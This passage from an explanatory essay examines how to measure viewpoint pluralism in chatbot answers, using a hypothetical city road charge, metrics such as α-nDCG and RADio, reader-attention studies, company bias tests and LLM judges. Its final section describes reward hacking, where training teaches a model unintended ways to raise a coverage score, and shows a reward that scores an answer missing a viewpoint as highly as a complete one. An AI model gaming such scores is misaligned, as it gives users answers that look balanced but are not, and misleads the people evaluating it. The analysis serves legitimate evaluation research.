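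However, the percentages measure only how many residents support each view. V4 includes a prediction that shops would lose customers, and the fact that 10% of residents hold V4 doesn't show whether that prediction is true. An answer that gives each view space in proportion to its support would also give a false claim more space than a true one if more people believed it. An answer should therefore also report the evidence on such factual claims, while leaving people to disagree about how much lost trade would be acceptable in exchange for cleaner air.

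The definition of a reasonable answer makes the target harder to set, because an answer can qualify either because the evidence is inconclusive or because a significant part of the population supports it. Suppose 20% of residents believed that the cameras enforcing the charge would damage their health. That belief could enter the Overton window on popularity alone, unless someone had conclusively refuted it or the developer excluded it for safety. But a strict minimum level of support would exclude new ideas while they are still unpopular.

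People can disagree even about which facts are settled. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu point out that a factual question can have several legitimate answers, depending on whose authority one accepts. They collected 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested whether four models would acknowledge the disputes. None did so reliably, and letting the models reason first made the results worse on balance. A model that presents a disputed claim as settled leaves out legitimate answers, and a coverage score won't detect the omission if the reference set also treats the claim as settled.

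Whoever sets the target also has to decide whose support counts, even within a single city. Commuters from outside the city would pay the road charge, but a survey of residents leaves them out. If the survey included equal numbers of residents and commuters, and 10% of the commuters held V1, support for V1 would fall from 40% to 25%.

### Can declaring the choice solve the problem?

Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't think any model of democracy is inherently better than the others. They advise a media company to choose one with its editors, based on its mission, and then select the metrics that follow from it. In *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*, Vrijenhoek (2026) still finds no universally true answer, and expects the choice to differ between a commercial publisher and a public broadcaster, and between a Dutch organisation and a Brazilian one. On this view,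 an organisation can't avoid choosing, but it can state its choice and how it measures the result.

This is a good reply to the complaint that a metric is not neutral, since no alternative would be neutral either, but it is a weaker defence of any particular choice. Readers who dislike a newspaper's mission can buy another paper, and they usually know roughly where each one stands. A chatbot may answer people in many countries under one policy, and its users see only the answers they get, so they can't easily tell whether it treats others differently. Helberger argues that openness about editorial logic matters because it lets a community hold the media to account. For a chatbot, that openness would have to include enough detail for outsiders to repeat the test.

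For the road charge, a developer could declare that the target population is the city's adult residents, that every viewpoint with at least 5% support gets equal space, that the answer states how much support each viewpoint has, and that the user's own opinion doesn't affect which viewpoints are selected. A commuter who lives outside the city could then object to the choice of population, and someone who wants space to be proportional to support could object to the equal shares. Anyone could test whether the user's opinion affects the selection by asking the question twice and stating opposite opinions.

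## Does it matter where and how an answer states a viewpoint?

Most of the measures so far give X the same score whatever order its six statements come in. But if the first three all express V1, someone who stops reading halfway will have seen only one viewpoint. Recommender and search researchers account for order by giving more weight to items near the top of a list, because people look at those more. This approach is less clearly suited to prose, where an answer can open with a viewpoint only to reject it.

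### Discounting repetition and rank

*Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Clarke, Kolla and colleagues, 2008) uses the example of a search for "UPS", which could mean a parcel company, a backup power supply or the University of Puget Sound. Most people probably want the parcel company, so a page about it should come first. Most people still looking after that page want something else, so a page about power supplies is more useful to them than a second one about the parcel company.

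Their measure, *α-nDCG*, turns this into a score. For an answer, with statements in place of documents, it works as follows:

1. A statement has a gain of 1 if its viewpoint is new. Each earlier statement of the same viewpoint multiplies the gain by 1 − α. With α = 0.5, V1 is worth 1 the first time, 0.5 the second time and 0.25 the third.
2. Divide the gain of the statement in position k by log₂(1 + k). The second statement then counts for 63% as much as the first, and the sixth for 36%.
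3. Add up the results and divide by the total for the best possible list.

If X states V1 three times, then V2 twice, then V3, its gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 1, 0.5 and 1, and the discounted total is 2.42. In the order V1, V2, V3, V1, V2, V1, the total is 2.63. The best possible answer with six statements gives all five viewpoints and then repeats one, for a total of 3.13. Dividing by 3.13 gives X a score of 0.77 in the first order and 0.84 in the second. Comparing X with the best order of its own statements instead would give scores of 0.92 and 1.00, with no penalty for omitting V4 and V5.

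Z's score depends heavily on α. With α = 0, Z gets a perfect score. With α = 0.5 it scores 0.49, even though it covers only one viewpoint in five, because each repetition of V1 still adds to the score. With α = 1 it scores 0.34.

Clarke and colleagues treat α as the probability that a document really contains the information an assessor found in it. A second mention has some value because the first label may be wrong, so α should be higher when the assessor is more reliable. The researchers also concede that repetition can help readers by making them more confident that something is true. In an answer, a second statement of V1 may give a new reason for it, such as cleaner air after lighter traffic, but that reason would earn almost no credit if α were close to 1.

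Penalising repetition can change which system scores higher. Clarke and colleagues tested a common search technique that takes words from the first results and searches again with them. It improved scores when repetition was not penalised (α = 0) but not when α was 0.5, presumably because it finds more results that repeat the first ones.

### Rank-aware proportions

Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, apply a rank discount to proportions. They use it for all five of the normative news metrics, including representation. Applied to viewpoints, the share of attention that each one gets is:

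attention share = (sum of 1/rank over its statements) / (sum of 1/rank over all statements)

RADio then compares these shares with a target, using the Jensen–Shannon distance with base-2 logarithms. In X, V1 gets 75% of the attention if its three statements come first and 58% if X interleaves the viewpoints. The table shows how order affects both measures, with the residents' shares as RADio's target.

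| Answer | V1's share of attention | RADio distance (lower is better) | α-nDCG (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, V1 three times first | 75% | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| X, interleaved | 58% | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Y, most common viewpoint first | 44% | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Y, least common viewpoint first | 9% | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Z | 100% | 0.63 | 0.49 |

Without rank weights, X and Y are both at a distance of 0.28 from the city. With them, Y is either much closer than X or much further away, depending on which viewpoint it states first. Y is so close in the first order because the weights happen to fall at about the same rate as support for the five viewpoints. If readers' attention followed these weights, an answer could avoid most of its false balance by putting the most common viewpoint first, without giving it any extra space.

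α-nDCG doesn't distinguish the two orders of Y, because it treats all viewpoints as equally important. (Y falls short of 1 only because it has no sixth statement.) The theory behind the measure allows some information to matter more than the rest, so one could weight each viewpoint by its support.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested RADio on articles that Microsoft News showed to a million users in autumn 2019. They compared four neural recommenders with two baselines, one that chose the most popular articles and one that chose at random. On representation, the distance from the pool of available articles was 0.12 to 0.14 for the neural recommenders, 0.13 for the popular selection, and 0.26 for the random selection. The last figure is odd, because a random selection should resemble the pool it comes from. Chance could move the scores a lot, since the first article in a list of ten has about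 a third of the total weight, but that is also true of the other recommenders, so it is unclear what the gap means.

The test shows how much can depend on order. For each user, the recommenders ranked the same small pool of articles, so each full list contained exactly the articles in that pool. Without a rank discount or a cut-off, the representation metric would have shown no divergence. On fragmentation, one of the neural recommenders scored much the same as the popular selection without the discount, but differently with it.

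### Does the discount fit prose?

The weights that suit news may not suit answers. Vrijenhoek and colleagues chose 1/rank over the gentler logarithmic discount because news readers look at only a small fraction of what a site offers. They note that the logarithmic discount is said to suit people with a specific query, who are more willing to scroll. A person who asks a chatbot about the road charge has a specific query, so by this reasoning the logarithmic discount would be the better choice.

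But neither comes from research on answers. In *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval*, Gienapp, Scells and colleagues (2023) propose that people read an answer from the beginning, pay less attention as they go on, and stop when they have read enough. They based this on studies of how people read documents, because they knew of no dedicated studies of generated answers. They say it is unclear whether a logarithmic discount is appropriate. They also point out that a short answer takes little effort to read, so effort alone will rarely make people stop.

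Other measures count words instead of ranks. *Overview of the NTCIR-18 FairWeb-2 Task* (Tao, Sakai and colleagues) describes a competition for systems that find researchers, films or YouTube content, either by searching the web or in conversation. The conversational part scored results on relevance and on how closely the mix of groups, such as researchers at different career stages, matched a target. A relevant item's weight fell linearly from 1 at the first word to 0 after 1,000 words. *Evaluating Group Fairness and Relevance in Conversational Search* (Sakai, Tao and Song, 2025) explains that the 1,000-word limit allows a reader four minutes at 250 words a minute.

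The next table gives V1's share of attention in X under each discount, assuming that every statement is 25 words long.

| Discount | V1 three times first | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Straight line to zero at 1,000 words | 52% | 50% |
| Logarithmic | 64% | 54% |
| 1/rank | 75% | 58% |

For an answer of this length, the order of viewpoints affects the score a lot under the steepest discount and hardly at all under the gentlest, so the choice of discount should be based on evidence about readers.

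In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid online workers and used webcams to estimate where they were looking as they read chatbot answers, across 1,336 sessions. On average, people gave more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They reached the end of short answers quickly and went back over what they had read, but with longer answers they spent more of their time near the beginning.

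Layout also affected where readers focused. When two answers appeared side by side, readers concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer but on text slightly further down in the left-hand one. Reading patterns varied even more between individuals. Some people read steadily to the end, some read to a certain point and went back, and some barely read the answer.

The participants had to rate the answers and spend at least 90 seconds on each topic, so they may have read more carefully than most users do. The topics came from popular Wikipedia pages, and webcams track eyes only roughly. Even so, the results suggest that a 1/rank discount is too steep for an answer as short as X, because most people would probably read all six of its statements. A discount makes more sense for an answer of several hundred words, although no single curve will describe every reader.

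One can avoid choosing a curve by calculating what readers have seen when they stop. Sakai and colleagues propose this for conversations, with a revised measure that compares the mix of groups with the target at each point where a reader might leave, then combines the results. *Plans for Evaluating Structured Generative Search Summaries* (Sakai, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the simple assumption that readers are equally likely to stop after any line. Under this assumption, readers of X would have seen 33% of the viewpoints on average if it states V1 three times first, and 50% if it interleaves the viewpoints. Readers of Y would have seen 60%. These figures are easier to interpret than α-nDCG, and one could replace the assumption of equal chances with real data about where people stop.

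Finding the best order is harder than finding the best set of items. Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos (2022) show in *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations* that repeatedly adding the best next item achieves at least half of the best possible score. This result holds for coverage and common measures of calibration when readers give less attention to items further down the list. Five viewpoints can be ordered in only 120 ways, so a program could try them all.

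It could not identify which of them made sense as prose, though. In *RADio-*, a simplified version of the framework, Vrijenhoek warns that rank weights are appropriate only when the order of a list is meaningful. A recommender orders items by estimated relevance, but writers sometimes begin with the view they are about to argue against. If an answer opened with the shopkeepers' fears and spent the rest explaining why they were mistaken, every discount in the table would still give V4 the most heavily weighted position.

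### Mentioning a viewpoint without supporting it

RADio's test on news had a similar weakness because it measured representation by counting the politicians and parties that articles named. Vrijenhoek later described such measures as proxies known to be inexact, and noted that a program might fail to match "President Obama" to "Barack Obama". Even with perfect matching, a larger problem would remain because an article can name a politician to attack them.

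Suppose someone rewrites Y so that it states V1 plainly but introduces each other viewpoint with "some people claim" and then rebuts it. A program that only detected which viewpoints were present would give both versions the same scores, including a coverage of 1.00. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan use a stricter rule that counts only the viewpoints an answer asserts. Under that rule, the new version's coverage falls to 0.20, the same as Z's.

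That rule works less well for an answer that takes no side. "Supporters say a charge would clean the air, and opponents say it would fall hardest on people with little money" attributes both views to other people and asserts neither. Giving it a coverage of 0 would be unreasonable. A judge needs to distinguish reporting a view with its reasons from reporting it to dismiss it.

Hedging is harder to score because unequal hedging is sometimes correct. If studies of similar charges had found little effect on trade, an answer could reasonably be more cautious about V4 than about V1. But V2 also contains a judgement about fairness, and no study could justify introducing that part with "some claim" while stating the case for clean air as a fact. A count of cautious words would not distinguish these two cases. A judge would have to decide what each hedge applies to and whether the evidence supports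 it.

An answer can also give a bad argument for a viewpoint. It could say that people want to close the centre to cars because cars are ugly, when most of them are worried about road deaths. Most automatic measures would count V5 as covered, since the answer mentions it without rejecting or hedging it. People who hold V5 would be more likely to notice the problem, which is an advantage of asking them whether they feel represented.

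### Tests of even-handedness

AI companies have published tests that cover some of these differences in treatment. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. Another model grades the answers on five kinds of bias:

- *User invalidation*: dismissing the user's viewpoint beyond factual disagreement, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
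- *User escalation*: repeating and amplifying the political stance in the question.
- *Personal political expression*: presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- *Asymmetric coverage*: emphasising one legitimate perspective or leaving out others, when the user did not ask for one side.
- *Political refusals*: declining to discuss a political question without a good reason.

Only the fourth resembles coverage or calibration. The first, user invalidation, comes closest to measuring dismissal, but it applies only to the person asking. If a supporter of the charge asked about it and the answer ridiculed the shopkeepers, that would not count as user invalidation, and the grader would have to mark the ridicule under another heading.

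OpenAI found low bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal questions had the largest effect on bias. The most common problems were personal opinions, asymmetric coverage and escalation, while invalidation and refusals were rare. On a scale where 1 is very biased, the worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and bias was about 30% lower in the GPT-5 models. OpenAI's own example answers also scored above zero, so small differences near the bottom of the scale are hard to interpret.

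OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of political bias. That figure is a poor measure of how ChatGPT answers political questions, because most conversations are about something else. OpenAI wrote the standard, used its own model as the grader and tested only its own products. The separate scores for each kind of bias are more informative than the total, because a model that refuses to answer needs a different fix from one that responds with contempt.

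Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tests models with pairs of opposing requests. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then to argue that the law weakens it. The *even-handedness* score falls if one side gets three full paragraphs and the other gets bullet points. Two other scores measure whether the model acknowledges counterarguments and whether it refuses.

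Fortune (2025) reports even-handedness scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Newer models have replaced these. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

Comparing pairs detects unequal effort well, because the two requests differ in little except the side they take. If a model wrote an enthusiastic case for the road charge and a reluctant case against it, the comparison would reveal the difference even if nobody could say how enthusiastic a good answer should be. But the test mostly measures whether a model is equally steerable in both directions, so a model could get a perfect score and still reply with Z whenever someone asked the open question.

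According to eWeek, the score for counterarguments checks for words like "however" and "although", which can introduce either a fair qualification or a dismissal. The earlier sentence about shopkeepers and bus passengers is a dismissal, but a score like this could count it as acknowledging a counterargument.

A tester who uses a single pair of requests also assumes that there are two sides. Asking for the case for and against the road charge would test V1 and perhaps V2 or V4, but V3 and V5 fit neither request well. The tester could instead ask for the best case for each of the five viewpoints and compare the answers on length, hedging and quality of argument. That gives ten pairs to compare. Residents who hold each viewpoint could also judge whether they would make that case themselves.

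## Do the scores agree with what people perceive?

A measure has *construct validity* if it measures the quality it is named after. Its scores should agree with other measures of the same quality and differ from measures of other qualities. Suppose a judge and a panel of residents both score answers about a road charge for coverage. If the judge's scores correlate more strongly with the length of the answers than with the residents' scores, the judge is probably measuring length.

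*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing language model scores with a design from psychology, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. Researchers measure several qualities, each in several ways, and compare all the correlations. For the road charge, residents and a judge could each rate the answers for coverage and for political slant. The residents' and judge's coverage scores should correlate more strongly with each other than the judge's coverage and slant scores do. Otherwise, the judge's coverage and slant scores may both reflect a single overall rating of each answer.

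### Do people notice measured diversity?

Recommender researchers have used intra-list diversity for two decades, but the primer *Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that they often don't check whether their similarity functions match what users perceive. Jesse, Bauer and Jannach ran four such checks in *Intra-list similarity and human diversity perceptions of recommendations* (2022), with 531 people who passed attention tests. Each person rated the diversity of three lists of seven films or recipes.

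In the first film study, with 223 people, the researchers calculated similarity from patterns in viewers' ratings. The table shows five of the nine lists. The other four contained the same films as two of these, in a different order.

| List | Average similarity | Perceived diversity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations, low similarity | 0.37 | 4.05 |
| Recommendations, medium similarity | 0.41 | 4.12 |
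| Popular films similar to each other | 0.41 | 3.86 |
| Recommendations, high similarity | 0.46 | 3.17 |
| Batman films | 0.51 | 2.37 |

The correlation between similarity and perceived diversity was moderate and in the right direction (−0.39). It seems to come mostly from the last two lists, which people rated as significantly less diverse than all the others. People saw almost no difference between low and medium similarity. Order also had little effect. People rated the medium list's diversity at 4.14 with similar films next to each other and 3.94 with them kept apart, although the researchers had expected clusters of similar films to make a list look less diverse.

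Jesse and colleagues found that a measure that works for films may not work for recipes, and concluded that researchers should validate each measure for each use. They also cite a study in which similarity functions matched people's judgements of news articles much less well than they do for films or recipes. Distances between opinions may also match people's judgements poorly, since an answer about a road charge is probably more like a news article than a film.

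Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska (2024), in *User Perceptions of Diversity in Recommender Systems*, used lists based on each person's own taste. Their 216 participants chose films or books they had liked, and then did two tasks:

1. They saw three lists of eight recommendations and picked the most diverse. A program had made each list slightly more diverse according to a different measure, based on users' ratings, genres or plot descriptions.
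2. They saw three more lists, all diversified with the same measure but to different degrees, and placed them on a scale from least to most diverse. They did this twice.

In the first task, 101 people chose the list based on genres, 72 the list based on plots and 43 the list based on ratings. In the second, people ordered a pair of lists the same way as the program 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even when one list had little or no diversification and the other had nearly the maximum, agreement rose only to 70%. The correlation between the real and perceived size of the difference was 0.30.

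Dokoupil and colleagues then calculated six diversity measures for every list, plus a seventh that measured how irrelevant the list was to the user. When all seven gave the same list the higher score, participants still disagreed with that ordering in 28% of cases. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because a person might order the same two lists differently on another day, but some may come from different ideas of diversity. When asked to define diverse recommendations, 59% of participants chose a mixed selection and 33% chose items unlike the ones they already knew.

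Irrelevance also matched the best diversity measure at predicting people's choices in the first task (61% for both). People may partly mistake irrelevance for diversity. The same could happen with opinions. A supporter of the charge might think an answer that argued only for V2 and V4 was varied, because it contained nothing the supporter already believed. Asking readers how diverse an answer seems is therefore not a reliable substitute for counting its viewpoints.

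### Can a judge predict whether people feel represented?

OvertonBench avoids this problem by asking people about their own viewpoint, not about variety. But collecting new ratings for every model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them on the 15 political questions. To predict how a participant would rate one answer, they gave Gemini what that person had written about the question and that person's ratings of the other seven answers.

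The judge's average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Averaging the person's seven other ratings gave an error of 0.70, and copying their rating of the most similar answer gave 0.72. The rank correlations with the real ratings were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.59, in the same order. The judge did only slightly better than both simple methods, so most of its accuracy may come from knowing how the person rated the other answers.

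An earlier test on 250 ratings supports this explanation. Gemini's average error was 0.59 when it saw only the person's other ratings and 1.05 when it saw only their written opinion. The second situation is closer to judging answers to a new question, which nobody has rated yet. To use this judge on the road charge, a developer would first have to ask residents to rate several answers.

Small errors in single ratings might still cancel out when comparing models. To test this, the researchers took one model at a time, replaced its human ratings with the judge's predictions, recalculated the scores and compared the new ranking of all eight models with the original. The rank correlation averaged 0.88, which they describe as high.

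However, seven of the eight models keep their human ratings in every comparison. Placing the eighth at random would give an average correlation of 0.84, so 0.88 is weak evidence that the judge can place a new model correctly. Comparing the predicted scores directly with the human ones is more informative.

| Model | Coverage from human ratings | Coverage predicted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.36 | 0.30 |
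| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The rank correlation between these two columns is only 0.26, mainly because the judge overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.10. The human scores are so close together that this error moves Claude from seventh place to first. Without Claude, the correlation is 0.68. Both figures are imprecise because there are so few models. A developer also can't know in advance which new model the judge will score wrongly.

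Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge to pick promising versions of a model during development and having people test only the finalists. Among the eight models here, the judge's top four include three of the four that people rated highest, while four chosen at random would include two on average. The judge therefore helps somewhat, although versions of a single model may differ less than these eight models do.

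The same caution applies to the judge's estimates for newer models. Grok 4's lead over GPT-5.1 is much too small to be meaningful. Gemini 3 Pro's much lower score is more likely to reflect a real difference. The judge is also a Gemini model, so favouritism can't explain the low score.

The human ratings look more consistent. o4-mini came first in the pilot by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which asked only political questions, and again on the political questions in the full study. The pilot grouped people by whether they chose a liberal, conservative or neutral stance, while the full study grouped them by their votes. So o4-mini's lead on politics doesn't seem to depend on how the researchers defined the viewpoints.

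The judge's instructions can also change what it measures. The original prompt asks whether one person would feel that the entire answer represents their view. This could count against an answer like Y, so Fu and colleagues wrote a modified prompt for answers with several perspectives. They describe it as an adjusted test, not a replacement. The change is sensible, but OvertonBench's participants answered the original question, so their ratings can't show whether the modified judge is accurate.

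### Do judges have political biases?

Judging which side an answer takes should be easier than predicting whether someone feels represented. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared three judges with three people on 200 answers. The judges' median rating correlated with the people's median at 0.85, and the two medians fell on the same side of neutral 80.5% of the time. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a weaker correlation of 0.63 on 100 answers taken from the condition where its judges agreed least.

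The 0.85 doesn't show that the judges were better than people, even though individual people correlated with each other at only 0.77. The 0.85 compares the judges with the median of three people's ratings, which contains less random error than a single rating. If individuals correlate at 0.77, the averages of two separate groups of three people should correlate at about 0.91. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found this kind of mismatch in tests of judges on descriptions of software. Judges often seemed to match or surpass people when researchers compared them with pooled human labels, but people did better overall once the comparison was fair.

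High average agreement between judges can also hide poor agreement on one topic. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score the stance of 16,076 answers. Their scores correlated at 0.92 overall but only 0.40 on gun control. When the two models labelled the answers, they disagreed most about climate change, often over whether stating the scientific consensus as fact counts as taking a position. Judges could disagree about the road charge in the same way, with one treating "a charge would cut traffic" as a statement of V1 and another treating it as background information.

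Random disagreement makes scores less precise, but a consistent bias can favour particular answers. Two findings suggest how this might happen:

- *Recognising one side better.* *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.
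- *Reacting to the speaker.* *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an experiment in which agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China".

Uneven recognition could distort coverage even if the judge treated every model alike, because a model would get less credit for including viewpoints that the judge rarely recognises. The Taiwan experiment measured agreement with a statement, not whether an answer contains it, so its relevance is less certain. But a judge that predicts shopkeepers will oppose the charge might well be less likely to recognise when an answer represents a shopkeeper who supports it.

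An overall correlation with people's ratings does not rule out such biases. Researchers should report agreement for each viewpoint and use judges from several developers, so that no model is the only judge of its own answers.

People's ratings have biases too. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations of models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. If residents knew which company's model had written an answer, they might rate the company instead of the answer. A test should hide the model's name and have residents answer a specific question about representation, not a general one about quality.

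### Are pluralism and neutrality different?

Coverage should also differ from measures of other qualities. Political neutrality is the most obvious one to check, since an answer that includes every side might be expected to look neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage with perceived slant scores from a separate project for 15 questions and seven models. In that project, 10,007 Americans compared pairs of anonymous answers from 24 models and judged their partisan slant (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as biased towards Democratic views.

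Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. For example, o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions, but the slant project ranked it second most slanted. Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that pluralism and neutrality are distinct and may conflict. They suggest that a bland, centrist answer can look neutral while leaving out minority views, and that an answer with many views can look biased.

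Seven models are far too few to establish a conflict. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive. One unusual model, such as o4-mini, could account for much of the result. *Coordinates of Capability* overstates the evidence when it cites this correlation as "proving" that pluralism is more than safe, centrist output.

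The interval rules out a very strong positive correlation, but this is weak evidence that the two scores measure different things. Noisy scores correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing, and the coverage scores of these models are close together. The conceptual argument is more convincing, because a sentence such as "The city should weigh the costs and benefits carefully" is perfectly neutral about the road charge but expresses none of the five viewpoints.

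The negative correlation could also arise because OvertonBench counts a viewpoint only if the people who hold it feel well represented, and an answer that takes their side may satisfy them more easily than a balanced one. On climate policy, for example, o4-mini's answer satisfied only the supporters of strict rules, but three other models' answers satisfied no group and scored 0. A one-sided answer can therefore look slanted and still have higher coverage than other answers. If this happens often, the correlation reflects a weakness in the coverage measure rather than a drawback of including many views.

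An experiment could separate these explanations. The Polarization Research Lab found that instructing models to be neutral reduced their perceived slant. Researchers could collect answers from the same models with and without that instruction, then measure slant, how well represented people feel, and which viewpoints each answer asserts. If the instruction removed viewpoints, there would be a real conflict between reducing slant and covering viewpoints. If the viewpoints remained but people felt less represented, those feelings would be a poor measure of coverage.

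### Does a pluralistic answer change its readers?

Even a score that matches people's perceptions may not predict what they learn. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) comes close to testing this. Participants read a text presenting both sides of a debate about data privacy, either in the original or after AI systems had retold it about a hundred times. Readers found the retold version much less diverse, by 0.92 standard deviations, and rated their understanding of the issue lower (3.39, compared with 4.71 for the original). But they were no more likely to think that the issue had one correct answer or that one side was being unreasonable.

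Readers therefore seem to notice when a balanced text loses much of its content, and to feel that they understand less. It is unclear how much of this came from losing perspectives, because repeated retelling may also have removed detail and made the text worse in other ways. Readers can also feel informed when they are not. For example, someone who had read only Z might feel quite sure that they understood the road-charge debate.

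One-sided content can shift opinions a little even when it adds no facts, perhaps just by repeating some points and not others. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) added AI summaries to search results pages, using only information already on the page. People who saw the summary at the top averaged 3.89 on the measure of issue attitudes, compared with 3.43 for people who saw none. They didn't spend significantly longer reading, so reading time probably doesn't explain the difference.

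The effect also depends on how people encounter the opposing view. In *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), attitudes changed more when people heard an AI-generated podcast before seeing search results than after. People who encountered opposing viewpoints changed their attitudes less, particularly when the second source repeated those viewpoints. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found that the effect of AI-assisted political argument on attitudes toward the other side depended mainly on which side participants had to argue for. That study was too small to show whether the AI partner itself helped.

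People seem to accept balance. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared three chatbots and found average trust was 5.49 for a balanced one, 5.17 for one that reinforced the user's opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it. Trust in the opposing chatbot was significantly lower than in either of the others. This suggests a developer could present several viewpoints without losing users' trust, though trust doesn't show that users understood the viewpoints better.

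None of these experiments tested whether answers with higher coverage scores teach people more about a debate. For the road charge, researchers could give residents X, Y or Z at random, then ask them a week later to list the main positions people hold and estimate how many residents hold each one. If coverage measures something useful, readers of Y should remember more positions than readers of X. They might also give worse estimates, because Y gives V5 as much space as V1. Researchers could test whether including the percentages prevents this mistake by adding them to Y for half of its readers.

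## What happens when models are trained on these scores?

A measure that works fairly well for comparing finished models can fail once developers train a model to maximise it. Training tests many variations and reinforces whatever scores best, so the model tends to learn unintended ways of raising the score, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Recommender researchers have optimised diversity scores for decades with less of this trouble, mainly because their programs choose from existing items instead of writing new ones.

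### Re-ranking a fixed pool

Many recommenders designed for diversity work in two stages. The first predicts the relevance of every item and keeps the most relevant hundred or so. The second *re-ranks* this pool, picking a short list that balances relevance against variety.

One of the best-known methods is *maximal marginal relevance*, which comes from search-engine research in the 1990s. It picks the most relevant item first, then repeatedly adds the item with the highest value of:

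λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest item already on the list

The setting λ runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value gives more weight to relevance.

Suppose a program has to pick five statements about the road charge from a pool of seven. Three express V1, with relevance 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The others express V2 (0.70), V3 (0.50), V4 (0.40) and V5 (0.30). Similarity is 1 for two statements of the same viewpoint and 0 otherwise. On relevance alone, the program picks all three V1 statements, then V2 and V3. With λ = 0.7, a second V1 statement scores 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 = 0.295 and V2 scores 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.49, so V2 comes second. The full list is V1, V2, V3, V1, V4. With λ = 0.5, the program picks one statement from each viewpoint.

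Steck's method for calibration looks at the proportions of the whole list instead of comparing pairs of items:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Try adding each remaining item, and calculate (1 − λ) × total relevance − λ × the smoothed KL divergence from the target.
3. Keep the item that gives the highest result.
4. Repeat until the list is full.

The method is *greedy*, meaning that it never revises a choice. For the viewer who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films, with λ close to 1, the first pick is a romance, because a list with only romance has a divergence of 1.13 and a list with only action has 2.86. The second pick is an action film, which cuts the divergence to 0.08. The final ten-film list has action films in second, fifth and ninth place and romances everywhere else, which is exactly the target mix. Within each genre, the method chooses films by relevance.

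The re-ranking program can only select from existing films to fill a list of fixed length, and each film's genre labels and relevance score are set beforehand. A seller might mislabel a film to get it onto more lists, but the program can't. A language model writes its own statements, so training can change how many it makes, how it words them and whether anybody believes them.

Re-ranking a fixed pool can't add a viewpoint that the pool lacks. Wu and Bodhwani likewise point out that when a system combines the outputs of several models, changing the weights can't recover a perspective that none of the models expressed.

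### Rewarding coverage

Fu and colleagues trained models to cover more viewpoints in a single answer. Their reference perspectives came from ValuePrism, the machine-written collection of values, rights and duties. To remove duplicates, they used an embedding model to flag pairs with a similarity above 0.65, then took three votes from a language model on whether each pair meant the same thing. If only three or four perspectives remained for a situation, a language model wrote enough new ones to reach five, and people reviewed and edited them. Nobody surveyed a population to find out which of these perspectives people hold.

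The models first learned to imitate 16,000 example answers, each with a list of "core perspectives" followed by a summary for the user. They were then trained with reinforcement learning on 12,000 situations. In this stage, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The score includes a reward for the right format, a coverage reward and a uniqueness reward. The coverage reward rises in steps of 0.3 to a maximum of 1.5, which an answer reaches once it covers 80% of the reference perspectives. The uniqueness reward is 0.3 if no perspective repeats another, and falls to 0 if 60% or fewer are distinct. The table applies these rules to the road-charge answers, assuming the program matches every statement correctly.

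| Answer | Coverage | Coverage reward | Uniqueness reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Y | 1.00 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Y without V5 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
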